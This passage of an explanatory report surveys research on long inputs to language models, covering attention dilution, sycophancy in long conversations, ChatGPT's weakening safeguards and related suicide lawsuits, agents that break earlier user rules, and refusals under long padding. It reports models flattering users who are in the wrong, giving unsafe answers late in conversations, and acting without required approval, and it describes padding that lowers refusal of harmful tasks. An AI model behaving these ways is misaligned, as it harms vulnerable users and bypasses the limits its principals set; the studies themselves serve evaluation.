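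Chroma also asked 306 questions about past conversations, giving models either the full record of about 113,000 tokens or only the relevant 300 or so. Every model did better with the short version. For Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, much of the gap arose because they often replied that the record didn't contain the answer. On the writing-advice questions, GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. A drop in accuracy can therefore reflect different failures, and Chroma didn't try to explain what causes them.

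### Recall, changing states and patterns in 2026

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test, covering 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. It distinguishes three uses of a long input. Recall means finding a fact that the text states. State tracking means working out how things stand after a series of changes, such as which cup hides a ball after many swaps. Pattern learning means inferring a tendency from many examples, such as predicting a chess player's next move from that player's earlier games. The researchers compared the benchmark's six state-tracking tasks and six pattern-learning tasks with standard recall tests.

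The strongest models were GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and Gemini 3.5 Flash. At 512,000 tokens, they scored close to the maximum on recall. But on three of the state-tracking tasks (cups, piles of coins, and a list of buy and sell orders), they often did no better than a simple guess and sometimes did worse. For the coins, the guess was that every pile still had its starting number of coins.

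The next table shows how the scores changed between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. Zero is the average of all 30 models at all lengths in this range, and each unit is one standard deviation.

| Model | State tracking, 8,000 → 128,000 | Pattern learning, 8,000 → 128,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 → 1.28 | 1.59 → 1.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.97 → 1.09 | 0.68 → 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 → 0.82 | 1.00 → 0.91 |
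| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.92 → 1.00 | 1.05 → 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 → 0.52 | 1.51 → 1.17 |
| Simple guess | −0.16 → −0.40 | 0.13 → −0.04 |

All five models got much worse at state tracking. Their pattern learning changed less, and Terra's improved. Among all the models, some scores fell by as much as 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. But a few models can't handle a 128,000-token input plus their own reasoning, and Yen and colleagues warn that this produced some scores near zero. The most extreme declines may therefore come from models exceeding their limits rather than from poor use of the input.

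The state-tracking results also can't show that length is the cause, because a longer input contains more changes to follow, and each change gives a model another chance to make a mistake, as in Guo and colleagues' swapping puzzles. The type of change also matters. In the coin task, raising the share of operations that were swaps between piles from 10% to 90% lowered scores by as much as 50% at short lengths.

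The test conditions made state tracking harder than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers told models not to solve the tasks with code, although a short program could track the cups perfectly. They also limited reasoning models to about 16,000 tokens of output, and some Qwen models used all of it listing swaps one by one. Raising the limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens sometimes improved scores, but raising it to 32,000 added little.

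Pattern learning is a cleaner test because additional examples give a good learner more information, so any decline suggests that the model is using the input badly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, given a long list of market data, had to predict the next price movement. It found that the answer matched the last number in two examples, treated this as the rule, and ignored the rest. On the forecasting tasks, many models barely beat a simple guess at any input length. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because short-term market movements may be almost unpredictable even with perfect use of the data.

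Near-perfect recall also depends on the fact being distinctive. Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion weights, scored 100% on the recall tests at 8,000 tokens and 99.1% at 128,000. On MRCR, where the model must reproduce the answer to one of several similar requests in a long conversation, its score fell from 91.1% to 62.8%.

Leading models also score lower on longer inputs in GraphWalks, a test of tracing connections through a network. According to Anthropic figures cited by the blog Agentpedia, Claude Mythos 5 fell from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at a million, and Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. But as with the cups, the problem also gets harder as the input gets longer, because the network is larger.

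### How attention divides among tokens

Both sides of the dispute over the cause rely on how attention works. Before a model produces its next token, it scores each earlier token by its relevance to the current step. It converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, then combines information from the tokens in proportion to their shares. Many units called attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own scores.

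If the fact the model needs has score s, and the other tokens have scores s₁, s₂ and so on, the fact's share is

a = exp(s) / (exp(s) + Σ exp(sⱼ))

The exponential function magnifies differences between scores. For example, if the fact is a single token with a score of 10, its exp(s) is about 22,000. An irrelevant token with a score of 0 adds only 1 to the sum, but a near-copy of the fact with a score of 9.5 adds about 13,400.

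| Other text in the input | Amount it adds to the sum | Share left for the fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 irrelevant tokens | 1,000 | 96% |
| 3 near-copies | 40,100 | 35% |
| 32,000 irrelevant tokens | 32,000 | 41% |
| 1,000,000 irrelevant tokens | 1,000,000 | 2% |

Three near-copies take far more attention than a thousand irrelevant tokens, an effect called competition. But a large enough number of irrelevant tokens also reduces the fact's share, which is called dilution. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) derives a lower limit on the share. If an input has L tokens and every other token's score is at least μ below that of the fact, the share is at least

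1 / (1 + (L − 1) exp(−μ))

μ must be about 6.9 for a thousand tokens and 13.8 for a million to guarantee that the fact gets half of the attention. Real scores vary, and a longer input is more likely to contain a token that happens to score highly. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) proves that, in a simple model, the fact's lead must grow in proportion to √(log N), where N is the number of distractors. A million distractors would then require a lead about 41% larger than a thousand would.

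The formula could also explain Chroma's finding about wording. If the question and the fact use different words, the fact may score 7 instead of 10. A thousand irrelevant tokens would then reduce its share to 52% instead of 96%. The formula doesn't explain why shuffling the surrounding sentences helps, since the words stay the same.

### Hiding the added text

If dilution and competition are the only causes, a model should recover fully when it can't attend to the added text. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems and placed up to 30,000 tokens between the information needed and the question. The tasks were adding three numbers from a list of 50 variables, school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), and programming.

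They first used essays as the added text. When the input totaled 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, could still recite 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems word for word, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than without the essays. They then replaced the essays with blank space, which generally reduced the losses but didn't remove them.

Finally, they blocked attention to the added tokens, which removes those tokens from the sum in the formula. The input then differed from a short one only in its position numbers, which the model uses to represent how far apart tokens are. The question was still 30,000 positions away from the information. The table shows accuracy with nothing added and with 30,000 hidden tokens.

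| Task | Llama 3.1 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Adding variables | 97.0% → 47.0% | 66.0% → 32.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% → 66.5% | 64.5% → 49.4% |
| Knowledge questions | 62.8% → 41.7% | 53.8% → 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% → 7.3% | 34.8% → 26.9% |

The smallest loss was 7.9 points. Du and colleagues conclude that longer inputs lower performance even with no distraction and perfect retrieval. The hidden-text result rules out dilution and competition as the cause of these losses. The claim about perfect retrieval is weaker because the models recited the problems in separate runs, and a model that can repeat a fact when asked may still fail to use it when solving a problem.

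The researchers also tested three larger commercial models of the time with blank space, which mostly lost less. GPT-4o added the variables perfectly at every length but lost 7.0 points on school mathematics with 30,000 tokens of blank space. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on the same task. Claude apparently lost 67.6 points on the knowledge questions, but its figures may be unreliable. Its published results for adding variables and programming are identical at every length, which suggests a copying error.

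### Leaving neutral text visible

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) argues that hiding text is a poor way to test the effect of length, because it leaves a gap in the input thousands of positions wide, which the model would never have encountered in training. A better control would leave ordinary, irrelevant text visible.

Liu placed a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in inputs of up to 32,000 tokens and asked for the code. The surrounding text was either neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or competing (statements in the same form, each giving a code for one of 51 nouns). In a third version, Liu hid the surrounding text in the same way as Du and colleagues. The input length and the position of the needed sentence were the same in all three versions.

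The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The last column shows the typical probability that the model gave the right code, relative to the probability with no added text.

| Added text | Accuracy | Relative probability at 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral and visible | 96–99% at 32,000 tokens | 99.6% |
| Neutral but hidden | 48–54% at 32,000 tokens | 30% |
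| Competing and visible | 11–21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens | 0.9% |

Neutral text barely lowered accuracy when the model could see it, but hiding the same text lowered accuracy by 46 points when the text consisted of numbers. This is strong evidence that hiding text itself reduces accuracy, at least in this model. The effect was much milder in the even smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B. Three of the other four models also stayed accurate with neutral text at shorter lengths, while OLMo-2-1B's accuracy fell to 91% at 2,048 tokens.

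Liu also measured the share of attention that went to the needed sentence in eight selected heads. In 126,473 trials on five models, the logarithm of this share explained 35–58% of the variation in the loss, while the logarithm of input length explained 2–8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the share fell to about 0.35, roughly half its original value, and then rose steeply.

### Competing statements or contradictory ones

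In Liu's competing text, the 51 nouns recur at random, so some statements give the river a different code. Inputs of 32,000 tokens contained about 50 of these contradictions on average, and Liu's description of the test includes no rule for deciding which code is correct. This changes what the result means, because even a careful human reader couldn't answer such a question.

The contradictions account for most of the loss. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, the models were right 97–100% of the time when the input contained no contradiction and 25–52% when it contained at least one. Statements with the same wording but a different noun did little harm. Liu couldn't test such statements without contradictions in longer inputs, because every competing text of 4,096 tokens or more contained a contradiction.

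The ambiguity also makes the attention measurements harder to interpret. When an input gives two codes for the river, a model may divide its attention between them because both are reasonable answers. Among inputs without contradictions, attention explained only 2–10% of the variation in loss, though those losses were small.

Better evidence for competition comes from tests with a definite answer. In Chroma's test, the question asked for a classmate's advice. Including a professor's advice lowered accuracy, even though it was clearly a wrong answer. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 about 128,000 tokens of random words and asked them to find five consecutive words in alphabetical order. Several models did well on the basic tasks. A harder version added eight runs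 that were in order except for two swapped words. Performance fell sharply as the tasks got harder in this and other ways, even when the input didn't get longer. Near-copies also require more checking, so attention may not be the only reason for the drop.

### Length may still harm reasoning

How much neutral text hurts performance could depend on the task. Liu's question repeats most of the hidden sentence word for word, which should give that sentence a high attention score, and the model only has to copy a number. The models in Du and colleagues' study had to calculate, answer knowledge questions or write code.

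Liu ran a small test with MMLU questions on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which scored 59.1% with nothing added. With about 4,000 tokens of added text, it scored 57.5% when the text was neutral and visible, 53.9% when the text was hidden, and 36.0% when the text was blank space. The much larger drop with blank space weakens the evidence from Du and colleagues' blank-space experiments, including one that put the needed information right next to the question and still found losses of up to 20 points. Thousands of consecutive spaces are unusual, so a model may handle them badly for reasons other than length.

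But Du and colleagues' first experiment used visible essays rather than a hidden gap or blank space. Llama 3.1 still lost about a quarter of its accuracy on knowledge questions and did far worse at adding variables. Liu's objections don't explain this result. The essays may have distracted the model, though they were unrelated to the problems and contained no rival answers. Liu accepts that length may harm reasoning, and has no results for reasoning questions with visible neutral text beyond about 4,000 tokens.

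Other studies have found that ordinary padding often lowers performance only slightly. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) used BABILong, a test that hides short facts in long unrelated text. On its simplest task, with 32,000 tokens of this text, Claude Opus was right 95–100% of the time, and deleting three quarters of the input while keeping the needed fact left it at 95%. Across three tasks and several lengths, such deletions changed the score by between −5 and +20 points, so the added text sometimes lowered scores. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), models processed many items at once. Padding each item from about 136 to 326 tokens barely affected performance, but adding more items had a larger effect.

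The evidence suggests that contradictory or similar statements cause most of the decline in performance when a model only has to find a fact. For reasoning, length itself may also reduce performance, but the best evidence comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Current models still need to be tested on the same reasoning problems with different kinds of visible text, at 30,000 tokens and beyond. Agent safety tests that add padding need the same control.

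### Changing attention directly

Liu only measured attention, so the results can't show that losing it caused the errors. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) changed attention in *The Intrusion Pathway*. They gave models an incomplete sentence such as "The capital of Germany is", preceded by an unrelated sentence about computers. This made "Berlin" a less likely continuation, even though the added sentence contained no rival answer.

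They then looked for attention heads that contributed less to the right answer while attending to the irrelevant sentence. The irrelevant text took up some of these heads' attention, and they contributed less of the information from the question itself. The text didn't directly push the heads away from "Berlin".

The researchers blocked about ten of these heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, from reading the added context when the model produced its answer. On four tests in mathematics and question answering with distracting text, this restored 57% of the lost accuracy on average. Blocking 20 heads restored only 31%, because the larger set included heads that also read useful information.

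This is good evidence that attention to irrelevant text causes part of the loss. It also shows that unrelated text can do harm in a short input, at least when a model must recall a fact from its weights. But Kukreja and colleagues identified the heads using added passages of about 12 or 100 tokens, and the models in the four tests had about 7 or 8 billion weights. These tests don't show how much of the decline at 100,000 tokens has the same cause.

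### Training on mostly short texts

Another possible cause is that models are trained on too few long texts. MPT-30B, one of the models in *Lost in the Middle*, was trained on 1 trillion tokens in sequences of 2,048 and then on only 50 billion in sequences of 8,192. The same study found that, for models with a separate component for reading the input, accuracy changed little with the position of the relevant information at lengths used in training, but showed the U shape at greater lengths.

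*Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) tested the training explanation by changing the training data. It trained a model with 7 billion weights on many questions about inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, with the answers depending on short segments placed anywhere in the text. This greatly reduced the model's weakness at using information in the middle of the input. Du and colleagues also suspect that training is responsible, because models get less practice using information far from the question.

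This explanation is consistent with the attention formula, which determines how a model divides its attention for a given set of scores. The model learns to produce those scores during training, so one trained on enough long texts could learn to score distant but relevant facts further above the rest of the text.

Results in *LEAPS* suggest that extra training on long texts helps recall more than state tracking. The base version of ProLong-8B, which had this training, scored 95.1% on recall at 128,000 tokens, compared with 54.0% for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. But on state tracking at that length, they scored almost the same (−0.43 and −0.45), both slightly below a simple guess. The models differ in other ways too, so this isn't a controlled test of long-text training.

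### Shortening the input

If competition is the problem, developers should remove contradictory and near-duplicate statements, which Liu recommends over cutting length. If length harms reasoning, removing irrelevant text should help too. Du and colleagues asked Mistral to copy out the information it needed, then solve the problem in a new, short input. On school mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays added, this raised its accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. The gain fits either explanation, because the new input is shorter and also leaves out the distracting text.

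Shortening the input works only if it keeps the right text. In the BABILong test, Claude Opus stayed at 95% when the researchers chose what to delete, but fell to 30% when they cut the input to a quarter of its length without checking for the needed fact. Coding agents can lose needed text in the same way when their input reaches its limit. OpenAI's earlier models relied on summaries of the work so far. With *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI introduced a way for its coding tool, Codex, to preserve earlier context and retrieve it later.

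## Long conversations with users: agreement and safety responses

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards for users in distress can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. Researchers have since run controlled tests on a related problem, which is that models agree with users who are in the wrong. The results suggest that the content of the earlier conversation matters more than its length, though the researchers have compared very few lengths.

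### OpenAI's statement and the lawsuits

In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might refer a user to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

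OpenAI published this on the day that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and isolated him from his family over about six months of use (Duffy, 2025, *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide*, CNN). They say that ChatGPT worked as designed, by validating whatever he expressed, and don't blame a safeguard that weakened over time.

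OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death and told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT's effects on mental health, including the one over this death (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). Families were still pursuing such claims in San Francisco in December 2026 (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

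OpenAI's statement is good evidence that the problem exists, because the company can examine far more conversations than outside researchers and has little reason to invent a fault in its own product. But blaming length is more comfortable for OpenAI than accepting the parents' explanation, and the company did not say how often the failures occur or how long the conversations typically are. A single case can show that a serious failure is possible, but not how common such failures are or whether length caused them, since people who talk to a chatbot for months about suicide differ in many ways from people who mention it once.

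Long conversations would also contain more failures even if every response were equally reliable. If each response has a 99% chance of being safe, the chance of at least one unsafe response is about 10% over 10 responses and 87% over 200. We also can't judge how reliable the safeguards were from the 100 referrals to help without knowing how many responses should have included one. To show that safety training degrades, researchers would have to compare the failure rate per response early and late in a conversation, for similar user messages.

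Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, found that three open-weight models gave safe responses much less often after about 100 turns with a persistent user. They caution that accumulated context may not be the only cause, because the number of turns, the user's messages and the model's earlier responses increase together.

### Changes to ChatGPT

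OpenAI has since reported improvements. According to The Decoder, the company said an updated version of GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI announced in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* that it had trained ChatGPT to use warning signs from earlier in a conversation when interpreting later requests that might look harmless by themselves. It had also introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry such signs from one conversation to another. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns about suicide, self-harm or harm to others.

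In OpenAI's own tests on long single conversations, safe responses increased by 50% where the risk was suicide or self-harm, and by 16% where the user might hurt someone else. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, the increases were 39% for suicide or self-harm and 52% for harm to others. OpenAI didn't give the rates before and after, so an increase of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% of responses or from 60% to 90%. The company designed the tests around difficult cases, so the results don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

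These changes address a somewhat different problem from the one OpenAI described in 2025, which was the concern that a long conversation weakens behavior the model had learned. The 2026 tests measured whether the model detects that something said earlier changes the meaning of a new request. A short conversation might not contain the warning sign, so more context can make a safe response easier, and safety summaries work by adding that context.

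### Agreement after two weeks of conversation

The parents complained that ChatGPT validated whatever their son expressed. What they described is an extreme form of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Training can make a model sycophantic before any conversation begins. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) studied whether the conversation itself makes sycophancy worse.

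The researchers recruited 38 students at American colleges, who spent two weeks asking a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini whatever they would normally ask a language model. Each student had one continuous conversation, averaging 90 queries and about 34,000 tokens. The researchers then asked five models new questions, with and without these conversations in context.

The questions came from ten posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and rewrote them as questions that any student might plausibly ask. Each rewritten post ended with a line such as "Was I wrong for not reacting more enthusiastically?" The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic only if it didn't even suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the answers, and it agreed with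 the majority of three human judges on 81.5% of a sample of 300.

The models answered with no context, after a student's real conversation, or with a memory profile that summarized what the conversation revealed about the student. Commercial chatbots use similar profiles to remember their users. The table shows the share of sycophantic answers without context and the estimated change, in percentage points, with each type of personal context.

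| Model | No context | Real conversation | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |

In three of the five models, the profile, a short summary of the conversation, had a much larger effect on sycophancy than the conversation itself, which would not be expected if length were the cause. However, the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and the researchers suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the information about the user.

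The results for a third type of context suggest otherwise. The researchers joined unrelated conversations from a public dataset, mostly about facts and writing tasks, to match the length of each student's conversation. This text contained nothing about the student, yet sycophantic answers increased by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. For the first two models, the effect was about as large as that of real conversations. Either the length or the text itself could explain the increase, since ChatGPT had generated the conversations and a model may continue in the same obliging manner.

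The estimates are also less precise than they look. The statistical model allowed the effect to differ by gender and political views, so the figures strictly describe only the reference group, the eight participants who were neither men nor liberals. The differences between groups weren't significant, but with so few people the study could easily have missed one. Llama 4 Scout produced nonsense after 55% of the unrelated texts and 38% of the real conversations. The researchers excluded those cases, so its increases describe only the contexts after which it responded coherently.

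Jain and colleagues also tested whether models adapt political explanations to the user. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without a student's conversation in context. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views on a four-point scale. Adding the conversation made no significant difference by itself, but the match was closer for students whose politics the model could infer, by a quarter to half a point when the inference was very accurate.

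None of these comparisons shows how sycophancy changes as a conversation grows. The students' conversations ranged from about 4,000 to 116,000 tokens, but the main analysis only compared having context with having none. Even comparing short conversations with long ones would not isolate the effect of length, since students who wrote more may also have discussed more personal matters.

### Personal and analytical text of the same length

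*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) reports a better test of length. It counts agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction or doubt. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw out unwarranted agreement, each in the voice of an invented person with a known background. A language model graded the responses, and its judgments matched those of human experts on about 92% of the examples checked.

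They gave the messages to 14 models, either alone or after a one-paragraph profile of the user, a conversation of about 32,000 tokens, or both. The analytical conversation consisted of unrelated questions and answers about mathematics, science and coding. The personal conversations came from the invented user or a different one, and some were mixed with analytical text. The table shows the average change in inappropriate agreement compared with no added context.

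| Text before the user's message | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Profile of the user | +6.97 |
| Profile, then personal conversation | +3.53 |
| Profile, then analytical conversation | +2.42 |
| Personal conversation only | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Analytical conversation only | −1.45 |

This is good evidence that content matters more than length. Personal and analytical conversations of the same length changed agreement in opposite directions, with a gap of roughly 3 to 4 points between them. A single paragraph about the user had a larger effect than either kind of conversation. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the increase isn't explained just by having a profile.

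Extra length seems to weaken the effect of a profile. The profile added 6.97 points when the message came directly after it, but 3.87 points when the analytical conversation came in between, compared with that conversation alone. This could be because the profile is then a small and distant part of the input and gets less of the model's attention. After a personal conversation, the profile added only 1.82 points, perhaps because the model had already learned much of the same information.

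But knowledge of the user can't fully explain the increase in agreement, because a personal conversation raised it even when the conversation came from a different invented person. Perhaps emotional or social talk leads a model to act as a supportive companion to any user, while a series of mathematics answers leads it to keep correcting mistakes. The researchers didn't test this directly.

The user's latest message also had a strong influence. Without any added context, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages in which the user seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of those in which the user seemed open to it. This 20-point gap is much larger than the average effect of any context tested. The user's profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, but by only 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

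The study used only one length, about 32,000 tokens, which is its main weakness as a test of length. The damage from a personal conversation might all occur in the first thousand tokens, or it might keep growing for hundreds of thousands. The small decrease after analytical text might also disappear or reverse at greater lengths.

The models didn't write their own side of these conversations either. The researchers gave every model the same fixed text and scored only its final response. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out how a model's own earlier responses could affect it in real use, where it may agree with a user once and then treat that agreement as a position to maintain. To test this, researchers would have to let each model write all its responses, and compare how it responds to the same user message early and late in the conversation.

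The result for analytical text seems to conflict with Jain and colleagues' finding that unrelated text made three models more sycophantic. The kind of text may explain the difference, since theirs included writing tasks as well as factual questions. They also asked about personal conflicts, where an agreeable answer is easy to give, and tested mostly different models. An average over 14 models can also hide increases in a few of them. In both studies, a short profile often increased sycophancy more than a long conversation did, so a developer who wants to reduce it should look at what the chatbot stores about its users before limiting conversation length.

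### Instructions spread over several messages

A long conversation can also make a model worse at an ordinary task. People often begin with a vague request and add the details later. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects 15 models. They took complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming and mathematics, and split each into pieces that a simulated user revealed one message at a time.

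On average, the models performed 39% worse than when they received the complete instruction at once. Their best attempts were only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task more than doubled, so most of the loss was in consistency rather than ability. The models tended to guess at missing details, propose a full solution too early, and then rely on that solution even after later messages contradicted their guesses.

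When the researchers also gave the models all the pieces as a list in a single message, performance was about 95% of what it was with the original instruction, so the splitting had removed little of the information the models needed. The order in which a model receives information, and its own earlier replies, can evidently hurt performance in conversations far shorter than those in the sycophancy studies. The researchers advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to start a new one with all their requests in one message.

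## Agents on long tasks: refusals, instructions and unwanted actions

Agents act through software tools and can take hundreds of actions on a long task, often with nobody checking each one. As with long conversations, longer runs would contain more failures even if the failure rate per step stayed constant. In some tests, however, that rate also rose, especially when a rule appeared much earlier in the context or the context contained many earlier failures.

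### More chances or a higher rate

If an agent has a constant 0.1% chance of doing something unwanted at every step, the chance of at least one unwanted action in n steps is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

If an agent has an independent 0.1% chance of taking an unwanted action at each step, the chance of at least one such action is about 10% over 100 steps, 63% over 1,000 and 99% over 5,000. A rise in incidents as people assign longer tasks is therefore not evidence that agents get worse as a task goes on.

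To detect a rising rate of unwanted actions, we need to know when they occur. If each step had a constant 0.1% chance of an unwanted action, 39% of runs would have their first one in the first 500 steps, and 39% of the remaining runs would have theirs in the next 500. A much higher percentage in the second 500 would suggest a rising rate. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends that testers report where violations occur and how many steps pass before the first one.

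Differences between tasks can still hide a rise in risk. Suppose half of all tasks have a 0.2% risk of failure per step and the other half have none. In the first 500 steps, 32% of runs fail. In the next 500, only 17% of the remaining runs fail, because most of the risky ones already have. The overall failure rate nearly halves even though the risk per step stays the same on every task.

This problem affects a debate about results from METR, an organization that estimates the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that agents have a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Ord later concluded that this chance falls as a task goes on. Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) proves that success rates at different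 task lengths can't show whether the chance changes during a task, because the same success rates can often come from a failure rate that rises, falls or stays constant within each task.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights completed 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks about four times as long. With a constant failure rate, it would have completed 0.758⁴, or 33.0%, of the longer tasks. The gap could mean that the failure rate rises during a task, or that the longer tasks were harder from the start. Another model, GLM-4.5 Air, failed before finishing the first part of the task in 1% of short runs and 25% of very long ones.

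Zhao avoided this problem by using the same task at two lengths. The 100 problems were chains of small calculations, each using the previous result. The 24-step version of a problem was the first half of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B tried each version of each problem eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. A second experiment suggested that most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, and little from the request for more steps.

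Errors also built up faster later in the run. If the second 24 steps had been as reliable as the first 24, the share of runs with all 48 steps right would have been about the square of the share with the first 24 right. The actual share was about 50 percentage points lower than that. This is good evidence that the error rate rose, but it comes from arithmetic in a small model and may have little bearing on unwanted actions.

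### Rules from earlier in the conversation

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence about unwanted actions. It tests agents in 103 scenarios covering areas such as finance, files and email. In a typical scenario, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting any email. After some unrelated conversation, the user asks the agent to continue the cleanup. The tests vary the length of the unrelated conversation and whether the user repeats the rule. The table shows how often the agent finished the task but broke the rule.

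| Model | Short history, rule not repeated | Long history, rule repeated | Long history, rule not repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8% | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |

The agent resumed the same task in every condition, so having more opportunities to break the rule can't explain these differences. The models could still follow the rule after a long history, since they nearly always did when the user repeated it. The long histories were only about 6,000 tokens, a tiny fraction of these models' context windows.

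If the risk of a violation rose from 1% to 12.4% per task, the chance of at least one violation over ten such tasks would rise from about 10% to 73%, assuming the risks are independent.

The researchers suggest that the added conversation draws attention away from the rule, but they didn't measure attention. They also tested only two lengths. The long histories contained 56 to 160 messages on other topics, so the number of messages or the change of topic could matter as much as the number of tokens.

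One remedy stores each rule separately, shows the model the relevant ones again when a task resumes, and checks every proposed action before it takes effect. With this system, GPT-5.5 never broke a rule in the test and safely completed 94.0% of tasks, up from 76.3%. For Qwen3.5-4B, a general reminder reduced violations only from 31.1% to 28.0%, while showing it the specific rules again reduced them to 4.3%.

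### Refusing harmful tasks after long padding

An agent should also refuse some tasks. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether long inputs affect these refusals. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks, such as creating and spreading disinformation, that require several tool calls, along with harmless versions of them. They chose the easiest form of the tasks, with detailed instructions and a hint about which tool to use first, and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding.

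With random tokens as padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only by half according to its results section, which would be about 40%. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length tested. DeepSeek-V3.1's refusal rate changed little until the padding approached the model's maximum context length, then jumped.

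These changes are hard to interpret because the agents also got much worse at harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on those tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. Grok 4 Fast refused fewer harmful tasks, but an agent that can't complete a harmless task is unlikely to complete a harmful one. GPT-4.1-nano refused more, but Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some refusals had causes other than safety training. For example, a model may decline a task because it can't work out what to do.

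Some agents made at least one tool call before refusing, so they might already have done some harm. These late refusals were a small share of the total, but the share grew with longer padding, especially for Grok 4 Fast. A better safety test would therefore report how much of each harmful task the agent completed, alongside its score on the harmless version at the same length.

GPT-4.1-nano scored highest on harmful tasks when the padding was unrelated fiction, followed by encyclopedia articles on related topics, random tokens, and descriptions of other tasks. This order fits the earlier finding that competing text does more damage than neutral text. However, some of the task descriptions used as padding were themselves harmful, which could have given the model a good reason to refuse.

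Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast also lost ability faster when the padding came after the task than before it. Padding after the task is closer to real use, where an agent's instructions usually come first and the record of its work follows. But that record consists of tool results and the agent's own decisions, which may affect the agent differently from fiction or random tokens.

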